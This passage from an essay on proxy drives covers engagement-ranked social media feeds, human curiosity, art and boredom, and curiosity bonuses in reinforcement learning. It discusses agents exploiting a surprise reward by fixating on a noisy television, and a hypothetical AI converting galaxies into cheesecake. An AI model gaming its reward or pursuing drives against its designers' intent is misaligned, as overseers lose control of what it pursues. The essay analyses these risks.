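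Companies test ranking changes on groups of users and compare the results. In *Ranking by Engagement*, an essay for the Integrity Institute, Tom Cunningham writes that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on a platform and are more likely to return than users with chronological feeds. In the full version (2023), he adds that executives care most about long-run retention, usually measured by the number of daily users, and would give up a lot of engagement to get it. Engagement is therefore a proxy for what the company wants, too.

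Some people who have worked on these systems object to the usual picture of them. A group with two decades of experience in and around large platforms writes in Lawfare that companies can't pursue engagement alone, because they also need an environment that people enjoy. Pinterest says it uses other signals as well. Social Media Today reports that its chief executive, Bill Ready, warned that ranking can otherwise surface the "car crash we can't look away from". Concern for retention gives users some protection, since people who come to hate a feed may leave it. But it protects them only from things bad enough to drive them away, and someone can return to an app every day for years while wishing they used it less.

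### A supplier that measures the response

Tinbergen and Perdeck changed one feature of a model gull at a time and counted how often chicks pecked at it. A recommender system does something similar for each user, continually varying what it shows and measuring the response. It can identify the mix of gossip, outrage and football that one person finds hardest to stop viewing, whereas a candy bar's recipe has to suit the average buyer.

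A limited appetite gives a person less protection against a supplier that can measure their responses. In the worked example of peak shift, the animal's response peaks at a cue strength of 5.7, which protects it from a cue of strength 100. But such a supplier can find the peak and offer a cue of that strength every time.

Boredom also becomes less useful as corrective feedback. When a user tires of one kind of video, the predicted engagement for it falls and the system shows something else. The user doesn't have to look for novelty, whereas a viewer of pornography has to click on the next film.

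The supply of posts also adapts. People who post for an audience can see what gets a response and make more of it, so the pool of available posts gradually fills with the kinds the system has favoured. The nearest animal parallel is the cuckoo chick, whose begging call natural selection can keep strengthening. But that takes generations, whereas a recommender can adjust to a user's response within the same session.

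### What engagement ranking selects

A system that predicts behaviour well might simply be giving people what they want. To test this, Milli's group recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

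The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The engagement-ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents. The ranking made readers slightly happier, as the researchers had expected on the theory that happy users return, but it also made them angrier, sadder and more anxious.

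Participants nevertheless rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. In this study, then, the mismatch between engagement ranking and what people wanted was moderate and concentrated in political tweets, where Brady's theory would predict it.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a larger mismatch among young adults. Participants said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they built for themselves resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly generated feeds did.

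### Whether people mean what they say

These results depend on people accurately reporting what they want. A sceptic can reply that everyone knows they are supposed to want serious journalism and less screen time, so a survey partly measures which answers sound respectable. On this view, what people do when nobody is asking is better evidence of what they want, and engagement ranking is based on it.

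The 2020 experiment by Allcott's group, published in 2022, is the best answer to this objection because it let people act on what they said. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also use it to set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. Nobody paid or required them to set limits, but 89 percent did. Their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limit feature for three more weeks.

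Paying for a limit on social media use is evidence that a person wants to use it less, not just to appear virtuous, and has trouble stopping without help. People also pay for drugs that reduce their appetite, but mostly to lose weight, whereas people who buy a time limit want less of the activity itself. This makes social media the clearest human case of people ending up worse off by their own standards. The same people choose one thing in advance and another in the moment, so the evidence doesn't depend on an observer's opinion of how they spend their time.

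In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the paid group was still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future.

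Allcott and his co-authors combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media about 48 minutes less a day, a 31 percent reduction, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated excess was under 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 percent.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and a limit feature without that guidance would probably have had less effect. But the experiment took place before short videos spread across most platforms, and the estimate rises when the sample is reweighted to resemble the American population.

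A deeper objection is that the payments show only that people sincerely wanted to use their phones less when they planned the next day, not that this desire should count for more than their sincere desire to keep scrolling the following evening. Most people favor the desire they had when planning, at least in their own case, and a standard of reflective endorsement does so by definition. But this is a judgement about which desires matter, and the experiment can only establish that they conflict.

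### Using a platform and wishing it gone

Someone with perfect self-control could still be worse off because a platform exists. If all of a student's friends make their plans on Instagram, it makes sense for the student to join, even if they would prefer that none of the group used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this on American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

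*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, describes how they asked more than 1,000 students how much money they would need to give up a platform for four weeks. The students knew when they answered that a randomly chosen sum might later become a real offer, made only to those who had asked for less, so exaggerating risked losing a deal they would have liked. The researchers also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to give up the platform together.

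| Users' average valuation of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when the researchers also ask others to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would *pay* for everyone to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

Among users, 60 percent on TikTok and 46 percent on Instagram placed a negative value on having the platform on campus. Students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay even more to be rid of them. When asked directly, 57 percent of Instagram users and 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform they used. Only 5 percent of students said this about a maps app, so the answers don't reflect a general dislike of technology. For TikTok, the choices involving money were more negative than the survey answers, whereas someone sceptical of surveys would expect the opposite.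 The two measures aren't quite equivalent, though, because the choices involved giving up the app for four weeks, not abolishing it.

Students who wished a platform didn't exist most often said they used it for fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 76 percent of them on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok. Time limits don't address this fear, because limiting one person's use doesn't stop that person's friends from using the platform. It also isn't clear that the ranking system is to blame, since a purely chronological Instagram that everybody used would put much the same pressure on anyone who stayed away. The study is strong evidence that people, at least students, can use a platform heavily and wish it didn't exist, but it provides little evidence about what optimization adds.

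### What happens when researchers change the feed

Although nearly a third of people's use goes against their own wishes, reducing it improves their wellbeing only a little. In the experiment by Allcott and his co-authors, paying people to cut down raised an overall index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. Access to limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. The gains came mostly from better concentration, and neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. In separate trials, people who stopped using Facebook or Instagram for four or five weeks improved by similar amounts.

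The larger of these effects is about 25 to 40 percent of what psychological treatments such as self-help or group training achieve. Still, the effects are more consistent with a steady waste of time than with serious harm to the average user. Allcott's group estimated the loss from poor self-control at about $4.62 per person every three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across all American users. By comparison, estimates of the annual value that a single platform provides range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

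Several teams have also changed how feeds rank posts, and they find that ranking affects political attitudes more readily than wellbeing. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on wellbeing.

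Switching the algorithm *off* had no comparable effect on opinions. The researchers attribute this to people continuing to follow conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them, so that even a chronological feed reflected its earlier selections. Removing an optimizer may therefore not be enough to correct the problem.

The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment with 1,256 American users of X in the summer before the 2024 election. Filtering out posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes made participants feel less negative about the opposing party, and amplifying such posts made them feel more negative. The researchers compared the change to about three years of the usual drift in American opinion.

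The largest test ran for six months around the 2024 American election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, gave 9,386 people a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each participant kept the ordinary ranking or received one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive discussion or reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but did not change wellbeing.

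Two other results count against a simple story about harmful optimizers. First, the alternative feeds reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. If X's own ranking had been maximizing time spent, nearly any change should have reduced it. Second, participants reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative feeds, especially the ones that added news or challenged political stereotypes. The researchers had chosen content they thought would be good for society, so an outsider's well-meant standard can also differ from the users' own.

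Participants used the extension only on desktop computers, and their friends' feeds stayed the same, so changing the whole platform could have larger effects. The experiments so far show that ranking influences people, but none has found a large effect on their happiness.

### Limits, better signals and the law

Most phones come with time limits, but few people use them. Allcott's group blames this partly on companies burying the limits in settings menus. These limits also generally let users override them at once, which makes them weakest at the moment of temptation. But if a limit can't be overridden, people who need the app for something important may give up on limits altogether. As a compromise, some participants in the 2020 experiment had to wait two, five or twenty minutes before extending a limit. The idea is that people are less tempted when deciding whether to use Instagram in twenty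 minutes than when deciding whether to use it now.

Platforms could also rank by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets shown to each participant this way, anger and sadness fell and happiness rose. Hostility toward the reader's own side also fell, but hostility toward the other side hardly changed. Participants also saw fewer tweets from the other side. People evidently endorse some of their partisanship on reflection. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, so a platform choosing from millions might do better.

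Platforms have difficulty building feeds around what users say they want because they rarely observe it, whereas they observe clicks constantly. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed users about what they wanted and built feeds from the answers. Participants preferred the resulting feed 48 percent of the time and the baseline 29 percent, with no preference in the remaining cases. Having users fill out a structured form instead did not reliably improve their feeds.

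Courts, legislatures and regulators have started to act on platform design. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. It was the first social media addiction case to reach trial, and thousands more are pending. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from showing algorithmically curated feeds to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the EU's Digital Services Act. Australia went further with a 2024 law that bars children under 16 from the major platforms.

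Any rule against addictive design has to separate addictive features from good ones, even though both increase the time people spend. Allcott and his co-authors suggest asking whether users would want the feature if they were choosing in advance. This would make reflective endorsement a legal test, and they admit that researchers know little about which features would pass. The test may not work for children, who might not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them.

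People have to act together to solve the collective problem. An American campaign called Wait Until 8th asks parents to pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same year at the same school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. By May 2026 at least 37 states had restricted phones in schools, which similarly changes what everybody does at once.

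### Drives under optimization

A beer bottle does not change when a beetle loses interest in it. When a drive misfires only because the environment is new, any correction that works once should keep working, because the environment does not adapt to it. A recommender system, however, adapts to some corrections. When a user gets bored with one kind of post, the system lowers its score and shows another kind, and a click on "not interested" helps the system predict what will hold that user's attention next time.

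The time limits in the 2020 experiment, however, reduced use by a steady amount for the whole 12 weeks, probably because the platforms had no control over the researchers' app. A better selection of posts could not reopen Instagram once it had closed. People who want to protect themselves from an optimizer seem to do better relying on a fixed rule that it can't influence than on their own reactions, which it measures and uses.

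Social media also fills a gap in the argument about AI because it involves an active search for whatever best satisfies users' drives, which the gulls and beetles never encountered. Someone other than the user runs this search. As the argument predicts, it has found things that many users would rather not spend time on. But the average user loses around 48 minutes a day and a barely measurable amount of wellbeing, which is far from the wholesale replacement of valuable things that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. This is partly because the search covers only posts that somebody has already made, and partly because users have other wishes, such as sleeping or finishing their work, and can act on them by closing the app or paying for a limit on their use. An AI searching for ways to satisfy its own drives might invent new options, and it would have no reason to limit its search unless it had competing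 drives of that kind.

The recommender system itself is a poor example of a proxy drive. Engineers train it to predict engagement, and it does so fairly accurately. So the fault, as with flattering chatbots, is in what the companies chose to reward. Feeds are therefore good evidence that an optimizer can exploit the gap between what people do and what they would endorse, but not that training gives a system drives that differ from its reward.

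## Human curiosity and art

Clickbait and mathematics both appeal to curiosity, and most mathematics does no more for its readers' survival than clickbait does. Yet people tend to regret the clickbait and take pride in the mathematics. Music is a harder case, because one well-known theory holds that all music is a substitute, and hardly anyone minds. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, lists curiosity and a sense of beauty among the drives that optimists expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to have.

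### What curiosity responds to

Selection presumably favoured curiosity because knowledge often proved useful in ways nobody could foresee. Decision theorists measure this usefulness by the *value of information*, which is how much knowing something improves the expected outcome of a person's best choice. Suppose a discoloured patch of ground has a 1 percent chance of hiding $1,000 and costs $20 to dig up. Digging loses $10 on average, so the best choice is not to dig. Someone with a metal detector would dig only if the money was there, and would gain $980 one time in a hundred. Knowing whether the money is there is therefore worth 0.01 × $980 = $9.80.

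Information that cannot change any decision has no practical value, but people will still give up money or accept pain to get it. In *When knowledge hurts*, volunteers could accept pain in return for learning immediately how a coin-flip lottery had come out. They couldn't affect the result, yet they accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials, and they were more willing when more money was at stake. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* lists similar experiments in which people gave up a substantial part of their winnings, paid small sums or made a physical effort. Many other species also give up part of a reward for information about it that they cannot use, according to *The neural encoding of information prediction errors*. The coin-flip result appeals to curiosity without being useful, roughly as sucralose tastes sweet without providing calories.

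*Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* concludes from such findings that animals may value information for more than its practical benefits. One proposal is that the brain handles information and reward with some of the same circuits. *Loss aversion, the endowment effect, and gain-loss framing shape preferences* adds that people value useless information in some of the same ways as physical goods. For example, they are reluctant to lose information they expected to own.

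In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in their knowledge. On this account, people are most curious about subjects they partly understand, because those who know nothing about a subject see no particular gap and those who have mastered it have none left. Min Jeong Kang and colleagues found this pattern in a 2009 experiment with trivia questions. Curiosity roughly followed the formula P(1 − P), where P is a person's confidence in their own answer. The result is 0.25 when P is 0.5, and 0.09 when P is 0.1 or 0.9. People also spent scarce tokens, or waited longer, to see the answers they were most curious about.

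The other theory, developed partly by roboticists, is that people are drawn to whatever they are getting better at. Alexandr Ten and colleagues tested it in 2021 by letting participants choose among guessing games, one of which was impossible to learn. The models that best fitted the participants' choices included recent progress, though participants also used their success rate to avoid games that were too easy.

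Neither theory fully explains curiosity. A mind that sought only to make progress in learning would soon lose interest in coin flips, because there is nothing about them to learn. The information-gap theory explains why people want to know how a coin landed, but it explains less well why some people devote decades to one subject. Curiosity probably responds to several cues, as a gull chick's pecking does.

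A person who pursues a useless answer may still learn something useful, whereas a mouse that drinks sucralose gets no calories. *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory* describes how curiosity may trigger dopamine release, which encourages exploration and strengthens memory. *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning* notes that people remember trivia answers better when they are curious, and also remember unrelated material they see while waiting for the answer.

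### Clickbait, gossip and proofs

A clickbait headline deliberately creates an information gap, and the article then gives a trivial answer or none. Readers who feel cheated are judging the article by their own standard, since they clicked to find something out.

Gossip is harder to classify. In a 2020 study, Megan Robbins and Alexander Karan analysed recordings of 467 people's daily lives and estimated that they gossiped for about 52 minutes a day, mostly in a neutral tone. Gossip about neighbours and colleagues is often useful, so it supplies the target as well as the cue, whereas gossip about a film star the listener will never meet supplies only the cue. Discussing the star with a friend may still help the friendship.

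Puzzles offer quick progress toward an answer their setter already knows. Yudkowsky and Soares mention useless puzzle games as a distraction that a more efficient mind would avoid. Pure mathematics often looks little better by that standard. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that none of his discoveries was likely to make any practical difference to the world. His field, number theory, later became important in encryption, but mathematicians had valued it for centuries without expecting such a use.

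Some useful knowledge also fails to arouse curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people long found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, while the physics often bores students today, though it is far more practical. Curiosity evolved before science, and a good story arouses it more readily than a differential equation does.

The Thor example shows that people can feel they understand something when they don't. In 1998, the psychologist Alison Gopnik compared the satisfaction of finding an explanation to orgasm, because both feelings reward something selection favoured and both can occur without it. In a 2002 study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then tried to write out how each one worked. Their ratings fell afterwards, because trying to explain the devices corrected their false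 sense of understanding.

Scientists and mathematicians face this kind of feedback constantly, since experiments fail and colleagues look for gaps in proofs. A conspiracy theorist can get the same satisfaction without it. They differ less in how curious they are than in whether they face such tests after an answer feels right.

### Whether music is a substitute

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake". He argued that cheesecake pleases tastes for fat and sugar that evolved for other foods, and that music similarly excites faculties that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech, recognizing emotional cries and telling one source of sound from another. Pinker grouped the arts with pornography as technologies for producing pleasure, and thought music could disappear with little effect on the rest of human life.

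Other researchers think music was useful in its own right. Darwin suggested that it began as courtship. In 2021 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published two theories together. Patrick Savage and colleagues argued that music evolved together with culture because singing and dancing in time helped people bond. Samuel Mehr and colleagues argued that it evolved as a signal that is hard to fake. In their account, a well-rehearsed group shows its strength to rivals and allies, and a singing parent shows an infant that it has the parent's attention.

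Music seems to bring people together quickly. In a 2015 study of seven-month adult education classes, Eiluned Pearce and colleagues found that people in singing classes grew close faster than those learning crafts or creative writing, though the other groups had caught up by the end. But a benefit today doesn't prove that natural selection favoured music for that reason. The neuroscientist Aniruddh Patel has compared music to fire-making, an invention that changed people's lives.

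Even under the rival theories, much music is still a substitute. If singing evolved for bonding, someone listening alone through headphones hears a cue of human company that isn't there. If it evolved to advertise people's strength or devotion, those people are absent. The target would be present only in live, shared music. Yet few people who listen to Bach alone would call the experience hollow, and it would be strange for them to change their minds after reading about how music evolved.

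In 1999, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein similarly proposed that visual artists exploit peak shift, the tendency to respond most to an exaggerated version of a rewarded cue. A caricaturist works out how a politician's face differs from the average and enlarges the differences. On their account, an Indian sculptor who carves a goddess with a tiny waist and full hips does the same with the female form. Ramachandran later compared such art to the striped stick that gull chicks peck at more than a real beak.

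This explains caricature better than it explains art in general. Vermeer's interiors exaggerate little, and the experiments with computer-generated bodies showed that people soon find exaggeration unattractive. In music, expectation seems at least as important as exaggeration. Vincent Cheung and colleagues (2019) asked listeners to rate chord sequences from American pop songs. Listeners liked surprising chords when they had been sure what was coming, and unsurprising chords when they had been unsure. Some of the pleasure of music may therefore come from the same habit of prediction that makes people curious.

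If any of this is right, something can be a substitute for what natural selection rewarded and still be worth having. The argument about AI therefore needs a further reason to expect that an AI's substitutes would lack value by human standards.

### What separates music from clickbait

Several differences could explain why people value some substitutes and regret others. The judgements in this table are rough and concern typical cases.

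| | Enjoyable at the time | Tied to another value | Takes skill | Endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | Briefly | No | No | Rarely |
| Celebrity gossip | Yes | Friendship, if shared | Little | Sometimes |
| Sudoku | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Usually |
| Pure mathematics | Often not | Truth | A great deal | Usually |
| Music through headphones | Yes | Memories, friendship | Not to listen | Nearly always |

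We can't distinguish these cases by whether people enjoy them, since mathematicians can be miserable for months over a problem they are glad to have worked on. But conscious experience may matter in a way that human examples can't reveal, because they always involve someone who is conscious. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an agent that makes genuine discoveries but has no conscious experience of them. He says he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible, but thinks a universe without anyone to witness it might as well not exist.

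He also imagines the reverse, a mind that feels it has made a discovery or helped a friend but has done neither. The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar "experience machine" in 1974 to argue that people want more than pleasant feelings. The evidence on what people want is less clear than either writer suggests. When Felipe De Brigard asked students in a 2010 study to imagine that they were already in such a machine, roughly half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to enter may therefore come from not wanting to give up the life one has.

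Still, a connection to truth separates a proof from a conspiracy theory, and a connection to friendship improves even celebrity gossip. Sudoku has little connection to either, yet people enjoy it without regret. Skill helps explain Sudoku's appeal, but listening to a song takes almost no skill, and some video-game players regret the hours they spent becoming experts.

Reflective endorsement fits the cases best, but mainly because it is the verdict that the other differences were supposed to explain. People seem to approve of a substitute when it serves something else they care about, or at least doesn't crowd it out. An hour of Sudoku passes that test, but ten hours a day would not. Whether a drive's products are worth having therefore depends on the judge's other drives. The AI in Soares's parable also endorsed its puppet shows, so an AI's own endorsement would not reassure anyone.

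### Boredom

Some people prefer pain to having nothing to do. In a 2014 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women gave themselves at least one electric shock during 15 minutes alone with their thoughts, after saying they would pay to avoid it. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* followed this up with four types of shock, including one of random strength. Participants showed no clear preference among them, and a large majority tried all four. More people shocked themselves when they could not sample the shocks beforehand, and many said afterwards that they had been curious.

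Boredom acts as corrective feedback on art because audiences tire of familiar work and artists have to try something else. The psychologist Colin Martindale argued in 1990 that this pressure drives much of the history of art, and reported that French and British poetry had become less predictable over the centuries. Boredom with a social media feed is usually a weaker corrective, because the next video is different enough to hold the viewer's attention but teaches them nothing.

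The effect of boredom depends on what a mind counts as repetition. Yudkowsky has observed that playing the same video game level forever is repetitive even if the pixels change shade each time. A mind that treated each change of shade as something new could play that level indefinitely without getting bored.

It is tempting to think that any intelligent agent would need boredom, since an agent that never tried anything new would miss better options. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can explore without disliking repetition. Imagine a diner who never tires of a dish, can judge it from one tasting, and has *T* dinners left. Each dish's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the diner tries *N* dishes, the best of them has an expected quality of *N*/(*N* + 1), and eating it for every remaining dinner gives an expected total of

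*N*/2 + (*T* − *N*) · *N*/(*N* + 1)

This is largest when *N* = √(2*T* + 2) − 1. With 30,000 dinners, about a lifetime's worth, the diner should try 244 dishes and then eat the best one every night for the rest of their life. The share of dinners used to try new dishes shrinks as the total number of dinners grows. With a million dinners, the diner should try 1,413 dishes, which takes up only 0.14 percent of the dinners.

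Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that loves cheesecake. It spends a million years and the resources of a galaxy testing recipes, then turns the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it found and eats it until the end of time. It knows that a human would be bored, and doesn't care. They describe this as a simplified illustration, and expect real AIs to have much stranger and more complicated preferences.

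The calculation assumes that the world stays the same. If ingredients spoil or a rival keeps inventing better dishes, exploration remains worthwhile, so an AI with competitors might vary its behaviour for a long time. But it would do so only to the extent that variety was useful, whereas people often want variety even when it isn't.

People disagree about how much variety humans want. Robin Hanson objected that many people are happy to keep winning money and status in the same way for years, and that they seek new cars or partners mostly for prestige. Many listeners also report playing a favourite song hundreds of times. But they hear other songs in between, and even the people Hanson describes have experiences that vary from day to day.

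### Fragments of a single selection pressure

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains how selection for reproduction alone could have produced many separate desires. Early brains evolved a separate reward for each kind of useful behaviour, such as eating, making allies and discovering important truths. Brains capable of long-range planning evolved later and used that ability to pursue the existing rewards.

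The shards include tastes for novelty, complexity, elegance and challenge, and Yudkowsky notes that people judge evolution's single goal by these tastes and find it dull. People judge in the same way in the cases above. A reader who regrets clickbait judges what their curiosity led to by a concern for truth or a wish to finish some work, and a mathematician who defends a useless theorem appeals to its elegance.

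*Value is Fragile* argues that because these desires are separate, losing just one could ruin the future. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this outcome implausible, because engineers skilled enough to instil everything except a love of novelty could almost surely stop the AI before they had finished. They use it to show that a mind 95 percent like a human might not produce a future 95 percent as good.

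The argument that losing one value is dangerous applies to a mind with enough power to get exactly what it wants. A few percent of people get little or no pleasure from music, but this doesn't ruin their lives or anyone else's, because they have other values, they live among people who do like music, and none of them controls what everyone hears.

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, but compares this with flight, where very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed for that result. If human values are fragile, somebody has to aim for them deliberately, and the chance of success depends on how well people can do that.

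Art and science support an optimistic reading of the evolutionary record. Natural selection rewarded only reproduction, but the proxy drives it produced led to music, mathematics and friendship without anyone intending it. In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, Yudkowsky argues that this unloving process created minds capable of love. An AI's crude early drives might also develop into something good.

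The results may look good to us because we judge them with the same drives that produced them. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky approves of the splintering of evolution's single goal into many human desires, but notes that he says so as a human. One of his readers cited Douglas Adams's puddle, which marvels at how well its hole fits it. Creatures that evolved to love something else would presumably be just as pleased with their own history.

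This second reading is too strong if it means that people approve of whatever satisfies their drives, because they plainly don't approve of clickbait. But the standards they use to condemn it came from the same evolutionary history as their drives. The record therefore shows that one species' proxy drives led to things that species values, but not how often a different set of drives would lead to things humans value. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a related warning that even if evolution reliably turns simple replicators into intelligent life, that is weak evidence that the good trend will continue.

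People can value pleasures they don't share, as Soares does when he counts alien kinds of fun as a good outcome. This somewhat widens the range of outcomes that humans would consider good. On that view, alien music could be worthwhile without pleasing human ears, as long as somebody enjoyed it and it wasn't one bar repeated forever. Those two conditions are also human standards, but they allow a great many kinds of music.

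Minds with a different history would be the best test of which reading is right. In reply to a reader in 2009, Yudkowsky rated the chance that an evolved alien would have something like pleasure and pain as high, a human-like need for novelty as medium, and a sense of humour as low. For a runaway AI, he lowered pleasure and pain to medium and the need for novelty to low. He offered little evidence for these ratings, and he made them years before companies began training AIs on large amounts of human writing, a source of human tastes that an alien would not have had.

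## Curiosity in artificial agents

Engineers have been building curiosity into machines since about 1990 to solve a problem in reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called the agent tries actions, and a training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, such as at the exit of a maze, and an agent that moves at random may never get there. A curiosity drive gives it something to pursue in the meantime. Because designers write this drive as a formula, anyone can work out in advance what would satisfy it, which nobody can do for a gull or a person.

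### A reward for surprise

The simplest version comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent has a predictor, a model that guesses the next observation, and training adds a bonus based on how wrong the guess was. In its squared form,

bonus = (observation − prediction)²

The designers wanted the agent to learn and used surprise as the cue. They reasoned that a large prediction error indicates something the agent hasn't learned yet, so a bonus for error should lead it to wherever there is most to learn. Schmidhuber later wrote in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that this design "optimistically assumed" the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

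Suppose the agent can either explore an unfamiliar corridor or watch someone toss a fair coin, with heads coded as +1 and tails as −1. The best prediction for the coin is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 however it lands. Always guessing heads gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Watching more tosses can't bring the average error below 1. The corridor never changes, so the predictor can learn it completely. Suppose its squared error there starts at 4 and halves with each visit.

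| Visit | Error in the corridor | Error on the coin | Improvement in the corridor | Improvement on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.004 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers the corridor at first, but from the fourth visit onward it gets more reward from watching the coin. All the bonuses from the corridor total 8, while the coin gives 1 per toss forever. During the first two visits the agent's behaviour looks just like an interest in learning, which makes this a very small example of shallow value overlap.

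### The noisy television

Researchers usually illustrate the problem with a television showing static. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) first tested the surprise bonus in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, without rewarding the agents for playing well. The better of the two main versions outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents also tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, where they could already predict everything.

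Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus worked because developers design games to lead a curious player forward. The games therefore resembled an ancestral environment, in that surprise and progress usually occurred together.

The researchers then built an environment where the two diverged. An agent had to cross a nine-room maze with a reward only at the far end. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent never found the reward. With one, it typically learned to reach the reward every time. When the researchers added a television and let the agent change the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, but in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

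Burda's group had not seen this failure in the games, so it designed a setting to produce it, much as Tinbergen designed his rod. Unlike the gull chicks, which could not make rods, these agents could produce a new surprise by changing the channel. This is a limited example of the argument's third premise, that greater capability lets an agent create its own substitutes, since the researchers had supplied the television.

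### Rewarding improvement

The experiment dramatized a problem that researchers had known about for decades. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber had already proposed the first solution in 1991, which was to reward errors that shrink over time:

bonus = error before learning − error after learning

The last two columns of the table show that the coin now gives no reward and the corridor gives less on each visit, so the agent moves on from both. Similarly, one theory holds that people are drawn to whatever they are getting better at.

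Improvement is hard to measure, however. Suppose the predictor moves a tenth of the way toward each observation. The coin lands heads, the prediction moves from 0 to 0.1, and the squared error on that same toss falls from 1 to 0.81. The program records an improvement of 0.19, although the agent is no better at predicting the next toss. If this happens on every toss, the agent keeps receiving reward from the coin. A predictor that averages all past tosses takes smaller and smaller steps, so this false improvement eventually fades.

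*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several bonuses on a simulated grid of 900 squares. Each square in one half kept the same pattern of black and white pixels, and squares in the other half showed new static on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well each agent's predictor had learned the fixed patterns.

| What the bonus rewards | Final error on the fixed patterns |
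|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting squares the agent has seldom visited | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one learning step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (the agent wanders at random) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimated noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

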